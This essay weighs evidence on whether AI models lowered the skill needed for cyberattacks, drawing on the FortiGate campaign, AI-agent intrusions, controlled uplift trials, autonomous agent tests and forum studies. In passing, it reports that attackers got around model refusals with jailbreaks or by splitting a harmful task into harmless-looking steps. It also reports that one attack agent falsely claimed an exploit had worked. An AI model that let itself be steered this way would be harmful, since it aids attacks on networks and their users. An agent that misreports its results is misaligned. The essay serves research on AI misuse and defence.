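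The theft shows that mass attacks on FortiGate firewalls did not need AI, but it doesn't refute Amazon's claim, which was about the number and skill of the people required. The number of leaked accounts doesn't show how many people stole them or how skilled they were. A fair test would need an attacker of similar ability who guessed passwords on FortiGate firewalls and explored the networks behind them without a model's help, and none of these cases includes one.

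Old thefts also still make break-ins more likely. The CyberSec Guru reports that earlier Fortinet leaks were one of the FortiBleed group's two sources of credentials. Even without AI, a criminal in 2026 could therefore get into more firewalls than an equally skilled one in 2020, simply because more passwords were in circulation.

### Attackers who got further with AI

The FortiGate attacker usually gave up when a network's defenses blocked the attack. Other attackers who used AI kept trying, and their cases help show whether that limit came from the models or from the person using them.

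In a case reported in July 2026, a lone attacker broke into a global organisation's systems on Amazon's cloud and tried to extort money. *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026), a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, attributes the findings to the security company Sygnia. The attacker first stole access keys from an application exposed to the internet. AI sped up most of the work that followed, including reconnaissance, making tools, stealing more credentials, setting up hidden ways back in and copying data. The attacker also interrupted some of the organisation's cloud services to show how much control they had.

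All this took 72 hours, and ThaiCERT reports that one person would normally need several weeks. If that means three weeks, AI made the attacker seven times faster, but the normal time is an expert estimate, and nobody timed the same person without AI.

This attacker got past the kind of obstacle that stopped the FortiGate attacker. No single mistake by the victim opened the way, so the attacker had to combine weaknesses in several systems. The FortiGate attacker's notes record one closed route after another, with little sign of such combinations. AI may not explain the difference, because ThaiCERT's summary calls this attacker "lone", which does not mean unskilled. The attacker may already have known how cloud systems fit together and used AI mainly to save time. The summary is also consistent with a less experienced attacker who relied on AI for the plan, perhaps using a better model than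 the FortiGate attacker had.

Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) has more detail about an attacker who built SecFlow, a system that gave short objectives to specialised AI agents. Some agents did reconnaissance, some tried to break in, and others collected data or wrote reports. They shared files, so one agent could build on what another had found. The system could also switch between Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen (a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba) without changing the tasks, so the attacker would lose little if one provider closed their account.

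The most serious break-in was at a district government in Beijing. A staff web application accepted files it should have rejected, which gave the attacker control of a server. From there the attacker reached an internal database server, copied 822 account records and created an account with extra privileges so they could get back in. They also tried several variations of the same method to gain greater control of the web server, whereas the FortiGate attacker would probably have moved on.

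According to Hunt.io, the attacker used AI to organise the work but relied on conventional programs, published exploits and leaked passwords for the break-ins. The attacker also had a privately built or customised remote-control program and ran the campaign from at least five servers. This attacker was probably more capable than the FortiGate attacker and had more reason to persist, because someone targeting a particular government office can't switch to an easier target. Capable attackers had already been using coding agents for some time. The China-linked espionage group used Claude Code in 2025, before the FortiGate campaign began.

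One SecFlow agent reported without evidence that it had exploited a vulnerability, and the system passed this claim on to later tasks. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet agents kept receiving assignments that assumed it was true, even though the attacker's written instructions required reproducible results before accepting any finding. ARXON, the FortiGate attacker's system, kept a similar store of past analysis and ran the same risk. An experienced person who read the results might have stopped after the third or fourth failure, which is one reason skill still matters when agents do much of the work.

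*Next Exploit Opportunities* (October 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes a criminal who used AI to steal credentials, copy databases and plan fraud involving internet phone calls. Both this criminal and TOXMAN found ways around the safeguards on the models they used. The Unit 42 case is interesting mainly for its breadth, because phone fraud and database theft require different knowledge. Someone who knows one could use a model to learn enough about the other to try it. That would be a gain in skill even if specialists would find each crime simple. But planning a fraud is easier than carrying it out, and many of the FortiGate attacker's plans failed.

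These cases show that AI could probably do more for criminals in 2026 than it did for the FortiGate attacker. They are much weaker evidence that it could have helped the same low-skilled attacker get further, because the people who got past difficult obstacles either showed signs of greater ability or left too little evidence to judge it.

### Why careless attackers dominate the evidence

Researchers learned about FortiBleed from an open server, just as they had learned about the FortiGate attacker's use of AI. The security researcher Bob Diachenko came across one of the group's exposed servers on 13 June 2026, and Paganini writes that Diachenko caught them only because of this. Hunt.io's investigation also began with an open server and led to four more.

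Relying on servers that criminals leave open can make criminals who use AI seem far more careless than they are. Suppose that 800 careful criminals and 200 careless ones use AI. If 1% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones leave a server open, researchers will find eight careful criminals and 40 careless ones. Five out of six published cases will then involve a careless criminal, although only one in five criminals is careless.

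Carelessness and low skill often go together, but not always. The FortiBleed group checked for decoy systems set up to catch intruders and limited when and where it recorded traffic, yet it left a management panel exposed. SOCRadar thinks the group put speed ahead of secrecy. The group also had far more to protect, since SOCRadar found over 450 of its servers. If each server had a 0.5% chance of being left open, a group with 450 would have about a 90% chance of leaving at least one open. Investigators can therefore find large operations through open servers, as well as careless people, and the criminals most likely to escape notice are careful ones who work on a small scale.

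A related problem is that AI use can go unnoticed. From Arctic Wolf's first analysis, FortiBleed would have seemed to be a campaign without AI, and only the discovery of TOXMAN's computer changed that. Other recent campaigns may also have used AI-written programs that look like human-written ones, so any campaign since about 2023 is a risky baseline for what criminals can do without AI.

A company that investigates dozens of break-ins is also more likely to write about one in which AI did something striking than one in which it gave bad advice and the criminal went back to older tools. This biases the published record towards AI's successes, while the reliance on open servers biases it towards careless users, who may get less out of AI. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

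The first of these problems matters less in the case Sygnia investigated, because the attacker revealed themselves by demanding money. But investigators who start from a victim's systems can usually see what the attacker did and have to infer how much a model helped. AI providers are better placed to see both, because careful and careless customers all send requests through their systems. They would still miss requests that look like ordinary programming, and anything criminals do with models on their own computers.

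## Experiments that give novices AI help

The FortiGate attacker's files don't show what the attacker would have achieved without AI. An experiment can compare results with and without AI, but only for groups of people, not for one criminal. Ideally, researchers randomly assign who gets the AI. The two groups should then be about equally talented and motivated, so the difference between their average results is a fair measure of uplift.

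The result also depends on who takes part and what participants without AI may use. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's ability to produce dangerous text doesn't establish uplift. They studied plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, set a minimum and a maximum level of education for their non-experts, and gave the group without AI a search engine.

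Security experiments often use capture-the-flag puzzles. Players attack a deliberately vulnerable program or machine to find hidden text, the flag, which proves they solved the puzzle.

### Contest studies without a control group

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single novice, one of the two researchers. She had never tried hacking but had about six years' experience running computer systems. She used an open-source hacking agent, mostly with older Claude models, to solve four of five puzzles from an Austrian national competition. The researchers compared her with 29 people who had tried the same competition the year before and answered a survey. She spent seven hours on one puzzle that took them less than two on average, but one hour on another that took them more than two.

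The survey group is not a control group. Nobody knows how this novice would have done without the agent, and only 31% of respondents said they had no experience using AI at work. The study is more useful as a description of how the agent helped her. She had felt overwhelmed because she didn't know where to start, and the agent suggested approaches and broke the problem into steps, much as the FortiGate attacker's AI-written plans did.

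*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 players in a 24-hour university contest. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study can't measure how much better they did than they would have without one, but it can compare people who used AI in different ways. Among players with little security knowledge, 91% of those with a lot of AI experience solved more than one puzzle, compared with 15% of those with little AI experience.

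The researchers measured AI experience by asking players how many security challenges they had solved with AI. Someone who has solved ten has also practiced security skills, so it is hard to separate the two kinds of experience, or to conclude that skill with AI can replace skill in security.

The contest's chat logs are better evidence of how novices go wrong. Players typically ran a command the AI suggested and reported the result within 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected a command. On hard puzzles, players with little security knowledge gave the AI too little information and then kept working on an approach that couldn't succeed. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly asked for the whole answer, which worked 13% of the time, about half the usual success rate for novices. One player with no security experience did much better by asking the AI to explain things and using the explanations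 in later requests.

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* covers a larger contest, held in November 2025. In it, 87 of 120 teams using AI agents (73%) solved at least one puzzle, compared with 441 of 958 human-only teams (46%). The company calls this a controlled comparison but doesn't describe assigning teams at random. Teams willing to set up an AI agent for a contest may have been more motivated or more skilled. Hack The Box also sells security training, which it recommends to employers in the report.

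Teams with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the human-only rate overall, but at 1.7 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 puzzles, while the best AI team solved 32. AI may help weak players most, but the pattern could also come from casual human-only teams that tried a puzzle or two and left.

### Trials that compare people with and without AI

Meta ran an early human study for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), its assessment of the Llama 3 405B model. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half technical staff from other fields. Each spent an hour on hacking challenges using a search engine, then another hour on different challenges using both the search engine and the model.

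This design compares people with themselves, so differences in talent matter less. But everyone used the model second, after an hour's practice, when they may also have been tired. The second set of challenges may also have been easier or harder than the first. Researchers can largely avoid these problems by having a random half of the participants start with the model.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested AI-written code, the kind of help that the FortiGate attacker most clearly received. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's programs.) Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks, either with code from mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

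A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would outperform a person without it, but the interval of 46% to 72% included 50%, which would mean no difference. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were too few for a firm conclusion.

Weaker participants also closed almost half of the gap to the best ones when they had the code. Some of this improvement could be luck, since some people chosen because they did badly without AI will have had a bad day and would have done better on the next attempt anyway.

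RAND, a nonprofit research institution, ran a larger trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

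On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 8 of 40 novices finish without AI and 15 of 40 finish with it, a gain of about 18 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 37, so AI could be useless to novices or could nearly triple their success rate. The RAND trial is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help them.

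AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. Random assignment makes the groups with and without AI alike at the start, but the people who finish may still differ. If AI lets some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, comparing finishers understates the time saved.

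Refusals also limited how much the AI helped. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-up requests. Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused when a user split a harmful task into harmless-looking steps.

The RAND trial ended the same month AWS first saw the FortiGate attacker, so its participants probably had models about as capable as the attacker's. Its results fit the campaign fairly well, since in both cases AI was most useful for getting started and helped little with difficult targets. But the participants used chatbots, whereas the attacker also had a coding agent.

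AI developers also test their own models, sometimes against a different standard. For *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) had expert testers use an Amazon model, connected through an MCP service, on practice networks. The researchers found a marginal improvement in cloud security testing and concluded that the model gave no material uplift in discovering and exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities. A model could pass that test and still greatly help someone like the FortiGate attacker, who needed scripts for processing stolen passwords.

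### What models can do by themselves

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that required no hacking knowledge, and intervened only when a program got stuck. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that almost everyone in the trial failed to complete.

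That conclusion is plausible, but RAND tested the agent and didn't repeat the trial with novices. A novice might describe the goal badly, fail to notice a stuck program or stop too soon. The challenges also supplied a target and a clear goal, which a criminal has to find or choose.

On the other hand, a novice who directs a model may get worse results than the model would get alone. Tang and colleagues ran autonomous agents on the puzzles from their contest. The best agent scored high enough for second place among the human teams, for less than $100. Agents could choose their own tools and react to errors, so they weren't limited by a player's poor instructions. As agents improve, novices may get the best results by handing over the whole task.

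Models working alone have improved quickly in tests. Bakker and Hastings (2025), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, connected GPT-4o to a game for beginners, and it solved 18 of 25 levels unaided and two more with hints. Anthropic entered Claude in several contests in 2025. In one for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour but only two more over the next two days. It solved none in the qualifying round for DEF CON, one of the hardest contests.

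By the following season, puzzles had become a poor test of the best AI systems. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues asked the organisers of a university contest for beginners about their AI policy (*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, 2026). The organisers replied that they didn't need one because models weren't much help. An agent the researchers built then solved 20 of the puzzles in under ten minutes. At another contest, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 puzzles. One of the three the AI couldn't solve involved a game on a physical console, and another required players to trick the organisers in person.

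Simulated networks are closer to what the FortiGate attacker faced, because each step depends on earlier ones. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. A model released in August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, while one released in February 2026 completed 9.8. UK AISI also found that models got further when it let them process more text, so the result depends partly on how much the tester or a criminal is willing to spend.

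A more recent test by the consultancy Booz Allen started with a stolen login, as the FortiGate attacker often did. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos took administrator control of the test network on every attempt, and three other models also took full control. But a test network has to contain weaknesses for a model to find, and some of the attacker's targets may have had none.

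### How far results on older models still apply

UK AISI tracks progress by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that models can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. The RAND trial used models from August 2025 and earlier. If the trend has continued for the 16 months since then, models can now complete tasks about ten times as long.

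The trials are therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI in December 2026, and probably understate it by a lot. They are still relevant to the FortiGate case, because that attacker was limited to the models available at the time.

Findings about how novices behave may stay accurate longer than success rates. Novices will probably keep approving commands they don't understand. That matters less if the agent's commands are usually right, but more if the attacker has to notice that the agent is pursuing a false lead.

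### Why good answers may not lead to success

Two biology studies suggest that the benefit of AI depends heavily on the kind of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult problems they solved on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI group beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

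In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks with or without AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. At almost every intermediate step, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, but this rarely led to success on the whole sequence.

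The gap between the two studies resembles AWS's account of the FortiGate attacker, who had accurate commands but couldn't carry out the plan when something unexpected happened. In both the laboratory and the campaign, people with AI made progress but often failed to finish.

The comparison is imperfect. Laboratory work requires manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply, but a coding agent can run commands for a novice hacker. The laboratory tasks were also achievable, since a few people completed them, whereas some of the FortiGate attacker's exploits could not have worked on patched systems. For one laboratory task, models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials, so both cases may involve bad advice as well as good advice used badly.

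### What contests leave out

The puzzles and simulated networks in these studies have no active defenders. In a real company, someone may notice the scanning, block the stolen account or disconnect a machine during the attack. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders, and point out that AI may be helping defenders too. A test without defenders probably overstates what a novice could do to a well-run company, but less so for the many organisations that don't monitor their networks.

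Contest players don't risk prison either. Fear of arrest stops some people from trying at all, and criminals who do try have to spend time hiding their identity. Studies of volunteers can't show how many of them would have attacked a real victim. This matters less for judging the FortiGate attacker, who had already chosen crime and made little effort to hide.

The freedom to abandon difficult targets, by contrast, makes a small gain in skill more valuable to a criminal than a trial would suggest. Suppose a novice could take over 1% of networks without AI and 3% with it. In a trial where each person attacks one network, with 80 people in each group, the researchers would expect about one success without AI and two with it, a difference they couldn't distinguish from chance. But an attacker who tried 600 networks with AI would take over about 18 instead of six. To measure this uplift, an experiment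 would have to give each novice hundreds of targets, including many that nobody could breach, and let them abandon any of them.

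## Studies of criminals' use of AI

Experiments with volunteers can't show how many criminals get as much help from AI as the FortiGate attacker apparently did. Researchers have to study many offenders to find out, as a team from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde did in 2026 by examining what criminals write about AI on their own forums. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, AI coding assistants have mostly helped criminals who were already skilled, and have done little to lower the skill barrier for others. Moses had written in Amazon's report that commercial AI services "can lower" that barrier.

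### How the researchers chose and read the posts

The posts came from CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has copied from underground forums. Anyone can join these forums, although some are reachable only through the anonymity network Tor. Their subjects range from hacking to romance scams and cheating in video games.

The researchers searched for words such as "Claude", "GPT" and "vibe coding", and kept the whole thread when a post matched. They discarded threads begun before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This left 97,895 threads, the latest from 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because the search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt".

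Software first sorted the threads by subject. It found 122 subjects, and the researchers judged 11 of them to be about AI. Those 11 never had more than 100 threads in a month. The true number of threads about AI was probably higher, because the software couldn't assign 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI to any subject.

Two researchers then read 3,203 threads: 600 drawn at random, half of them spread evenly across the subjects, and 2,603 that a language model had picked as being about vibe coding or hacking with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The threads the model picked were longer and more detailed, but the researchers concluded that they would have been badly misleading on their own, because vibe coding was a small part of what forum members did with AI. Likewise, people who look for AI-assisted attackers will find some, but won't learn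 from the search how rare they are.

The team later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads for the new period. Its findings about 2026 are therefore based on much less reading than those about earlier years.

### What forum members got from AI

Until the end of 2025, forum members used AI mainly for small moneymaking schemes. They filled websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising revenue, sold AI-written e-books, and ran romance scams and social media bots. Each article or message earns little, so these schemes require many of them. Criminals had automated much of this work before they had language models.

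Members who used AI for programming mostly wrote ordinary software, often for their day jobs or hobbies. AI saved them from searching the web for error messages or looking up commands. Those who benefited could usually program already, and knew how to divide a job into steps and spot mistakes. Low-skilled members gained little from vibe coding compared with using the ready-made scripts shared on the forums. The researchers found no credible account of a member using a model to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware.

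"Dark AI" models were also a disappointment. Sellers advertised them as built for crime or stripped of their safeguards, and WormGPT is the best known. Many members asked for free access, but few described doing anything useful with the models. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

Interest in Dark AI fell after early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a mainstream model to answer requests it would normally refuse. By the end of that year, working jailbreaks were hard to find and often lasted only days. Many members thought DeepSeek had weaker safeguards than American models. That could be one reason the FortiGate attacker used DeepSeek as well as Claude, but no published evidence confirms it.

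Vibe coding, mostly with Claude, spread widely on the forums from January 2026. Members still used it largely for the ordinary software an illegal business needs, and only those with existing skills used it effectively. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Others found they couldn't maintain programs they didn't understand, or announced a finished project and then complained that it made no money. The researchers concluded that AI-assisted programming had become normal, so it gave nobody much of an advantage over other criminals.

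### Why AI helped beginners so little

The researchers' main explanation is that beginners could already get attack tools from forums, where members sell them and give them away once they become less effective. A beginner can use one of these tools immediately, and other people have already found many of its faults. To get the same tool from a model, the beginner has to describe it, test it and notice what is wrong with it. Using a model is therefore only worthwhile if the result is better than the best script the beginner could download.

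Programming is also a small part of most cybercrime. A criminal business has to find customers, run servers, collect payments and keep platforms from closing its accounts. Making code easier to write doesn't help much if one of those other tasks is what limits the business. The University of Strathclyde adds that many offenders lack the skills, time or resources to turn AI tools into new criminal capabilities.

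The third explanation is that people learn to hack partly by joining a community, where they make contacts, get advice and earn a reputation. A chatbot can explain a technique but can't offer any of that. Forum members complained about AI-written posts because they came to the forums to talk to people. Even the long discussions of Dark AI seemed to the researchers more like a shared hobby than preparation for crime.

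AI companies' safeguards also made it harder to use a model for crime on a large scale, because determined users could get around them only with effort.

The researchers based these explanations on forum posts and didn't interview members or test their skills. Successful criminals may keep a profitable method to themselves, and experienced hackers, whose status depends on skill, have a reason to belittle newcomers who use AI. On the problem of secrecy, the researchers argued that if AI were greatly helping beginners, somebody would be selling tools, services or guides based on it, but they found hardly any such trade.

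### What Google sees

Google can see what attackers ask a model to do, which forum researchers can't. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) studies misuse of Google's model Gemini, break-ins investigated by its subsidiary Mandiant, and attacker groups it already tracks. The February edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malware. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers, like everyone else, most often use models for research and solving problems.

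The May report also says that this help lowers the barrier to entry for complex attacks. But its main examples are government-linked groups and a partnership of "prominent" criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown vulnerability on a large scale. In these cases, AI helped people who were already capable, as the forum researchers also found.

Google didn't think those criminals had used Gemini, so it had no record of their requests. It inferred from the style of their code that the criminals had used a model to help write it, much as AWS did with the FortiGate attacker's reconnaissance tool. The code also contained a better clue, an invented severity score for the vulnerability, which a human author would have had little reason to make up.

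In another report, Google wrote that AI tools developed by criminals had lowered the barrier for less sophisticated attackers. This contradicts the forum study, which has better evidence on this point. Google said it monitors the market for such tools, but advertisements only show what is for sale, and the forum researchers found few satisfied users.

Large numbers in reports of misuse may have little to do with hacking. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* mentions more than 100,000 prompts from people who were trying to copy Gemini's reasoning abilities rather than break into a network.

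Google's later reports describe a rapid change. In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). It considered the cost of the best models and of computing power one of the main barriers. By November, it had found a system that compares software before and after a security update, works out what the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it without human involvement. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that this system, too, was on an exposed server.

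Several groups also used free AI security-testing systems in real break-ins, including HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI, both of which investigators had linked to the FortiGate attacker. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used another such system, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that someone used a modified version of a fourth, PentAGI, to scan many organisations in Asia between late August and early October.

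AI may also be getting cheaper for criminals. Some now break into companies' cloud accounts and resell the accounts' access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But forum members complained of sellers who took payment for access to Claude that didn't exist.

John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in the Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that most attackers still go after known, unfixed weaknesses, but much faster and at greater scale. The FortiGate campaign fits that description well. Google also noted that after two security updates in October, people posted hundreds of AI-written exploits that didn't work. Producing something that looks like an exploit is evidently easy with AI, but producing a working one is much harder for someone who lacks the skill to test it.

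The Google reports are good evidence of what some attackers can do with AI, but a collection of striking cases can't show what share of attackers use it or how many tried it and failed. Google also can't read requests to other companies' models, so it could have missed everything the FortiGate attacker asked Claude and DeepSeek.

### What incident responders see

Companies that investigate break-ins have evidence from victims. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Report* (2026), a press release about its investigators' work, covers more than 750 serious incidents. Its title attributes most breaches to AI and complex computer systems. The company's summary, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), adds that the incidents took place in more than 50 countries.

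Attackers exploited weak logins and similar identity problems in 89% of the investigations. This figure is the most relevant to the FortiGate case, since a guessed FortiGate password would count as one of these problems whether or not the attacker had used AI.

Palo Alto Networks reported that attacks had become four times faster in a year. Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* reports a fall from five hours to about 72 minutes and says this indicates that AI may be contributing. Computer & Automation's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* explains that the 72 minutes is the time between getting in and copying data out in the fastest cases. The figure is weak evidence of how much AI contributed, because the fastest attacks can speed up without the typical one changing, and better scripts or more stolen passwords can also speed them up.

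The incidents are not a random sample of attacks either. Computer Weekly's *Palo Alto Networks* notes that they involved the company's own customers. They won't include small organisations that can't afford professional investigators, or organisations that never noticed an intruder. Most of the FortiGate attacker's failures would be missing too, since a company has little reason to call in investigators when an attacker tries a few things and leaves.

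Each kind of evidence therefore uses a different test for whether a criminal used AI.

| Evidence | What counts as AI use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Members discuss AI or describe using it | Private groups, people who don't post, and successes that people keep secret |
| An AI provider's reports | Suspicious requests to its own model, or AI tools and AI-like code found in investigations | Requests to other companies' models, models on criminals' own computers, and requests that look innocent |
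| Investigations of break-ins | Traces of AI tools, or speed that suggests automation | Programs a model wrote that look human-written, and attacks nobody reported |
| The FBI's alert | Use of one particular system, ARTEX | Attackers who use other systems, or who only have a model write programs |

### Can Amazon and the forum researchers both be right?

The FortiGate attacker may have been more skilled than the headlines suggested. Even the low-to-medium ability that AWS described would put the attacker ahead of many beginners on the forums. If the attacker was as capable as the more skilled members, the case would agree with the study. This probably explains part of the disagreement, but nobody can say how much because AWS and the forum researchers didn't measure skill on the same scale.

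Studies of forums may also miss people like this attacker. No published account links the attacker to a forum, and someone working alone with a model has less need for one. The researchers respond that real successes would have produced a trade in AI-based tools. That argument is weaker for this kind of attack, because the attacker could get HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI free from their developers and use commercial models through ordinary accounts, which left little for a forum seller to offer. The researchers also found that when forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use the agents that legitimate companies already sold.

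The case might instead have been an early exception. The attacker was using HexStrike by December 2025, just before vibe coding took off on the forums. If AI had been about to make many beginners capable, the forums should have shown signs of it by July 2026, but that month beginners were still complaining that current models were little use to them without expertise. Google's most striking findings and the FBI's alert came later, and agents have improved since. The study could well be right about the period it covered and already out of date. The later reports don't settle this, because they rarely establish how skilled the attackers were.

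Amazon and the researchers were also answering different questions. Suppose 10,000 beginners try AI and one in 100 becomes able to run a campaign like this one. Someone reading their posts would find 99 disappointed people for every success and correctly conclude that AI rarely helps beginners. But there would still be 100 new attackers, who would breach 60,000 firewalls if each breached 600. Moses's claim that AI "can" lower the barrier would be true even if only a few beginners succeeded. Many more would have to succeed for AI to have made cybercrime easy for beginners in general, and the forum study is good evidence that this had not happened by mid-2026.

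The most convincing reconciliation is that AI replaced the work of combining tools more than the skill of making them. AI adds little when a ready-made script does exactly what a criminal wants, but such scripts are less useful to someone who needs a scanner's results in a particular form, or wants to pass the contents of hundreds of stolen configuration files to another program. One forum member, working on a harmless task, reported trying ten existing scripts for downloading and summarising emails. None did quite what was needed, but ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time.

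Much of the FortiGate attacker's software was glue code that met the same sort of need. This explains how AI could be valuable to the attacker even though free attack tools were plentiful, and why it helped so little once those tools stopped working. Few beginners on the forums benefited in the same way, because a person has to know which tools exist and what they want done with the results before asking a model to connect the tools.
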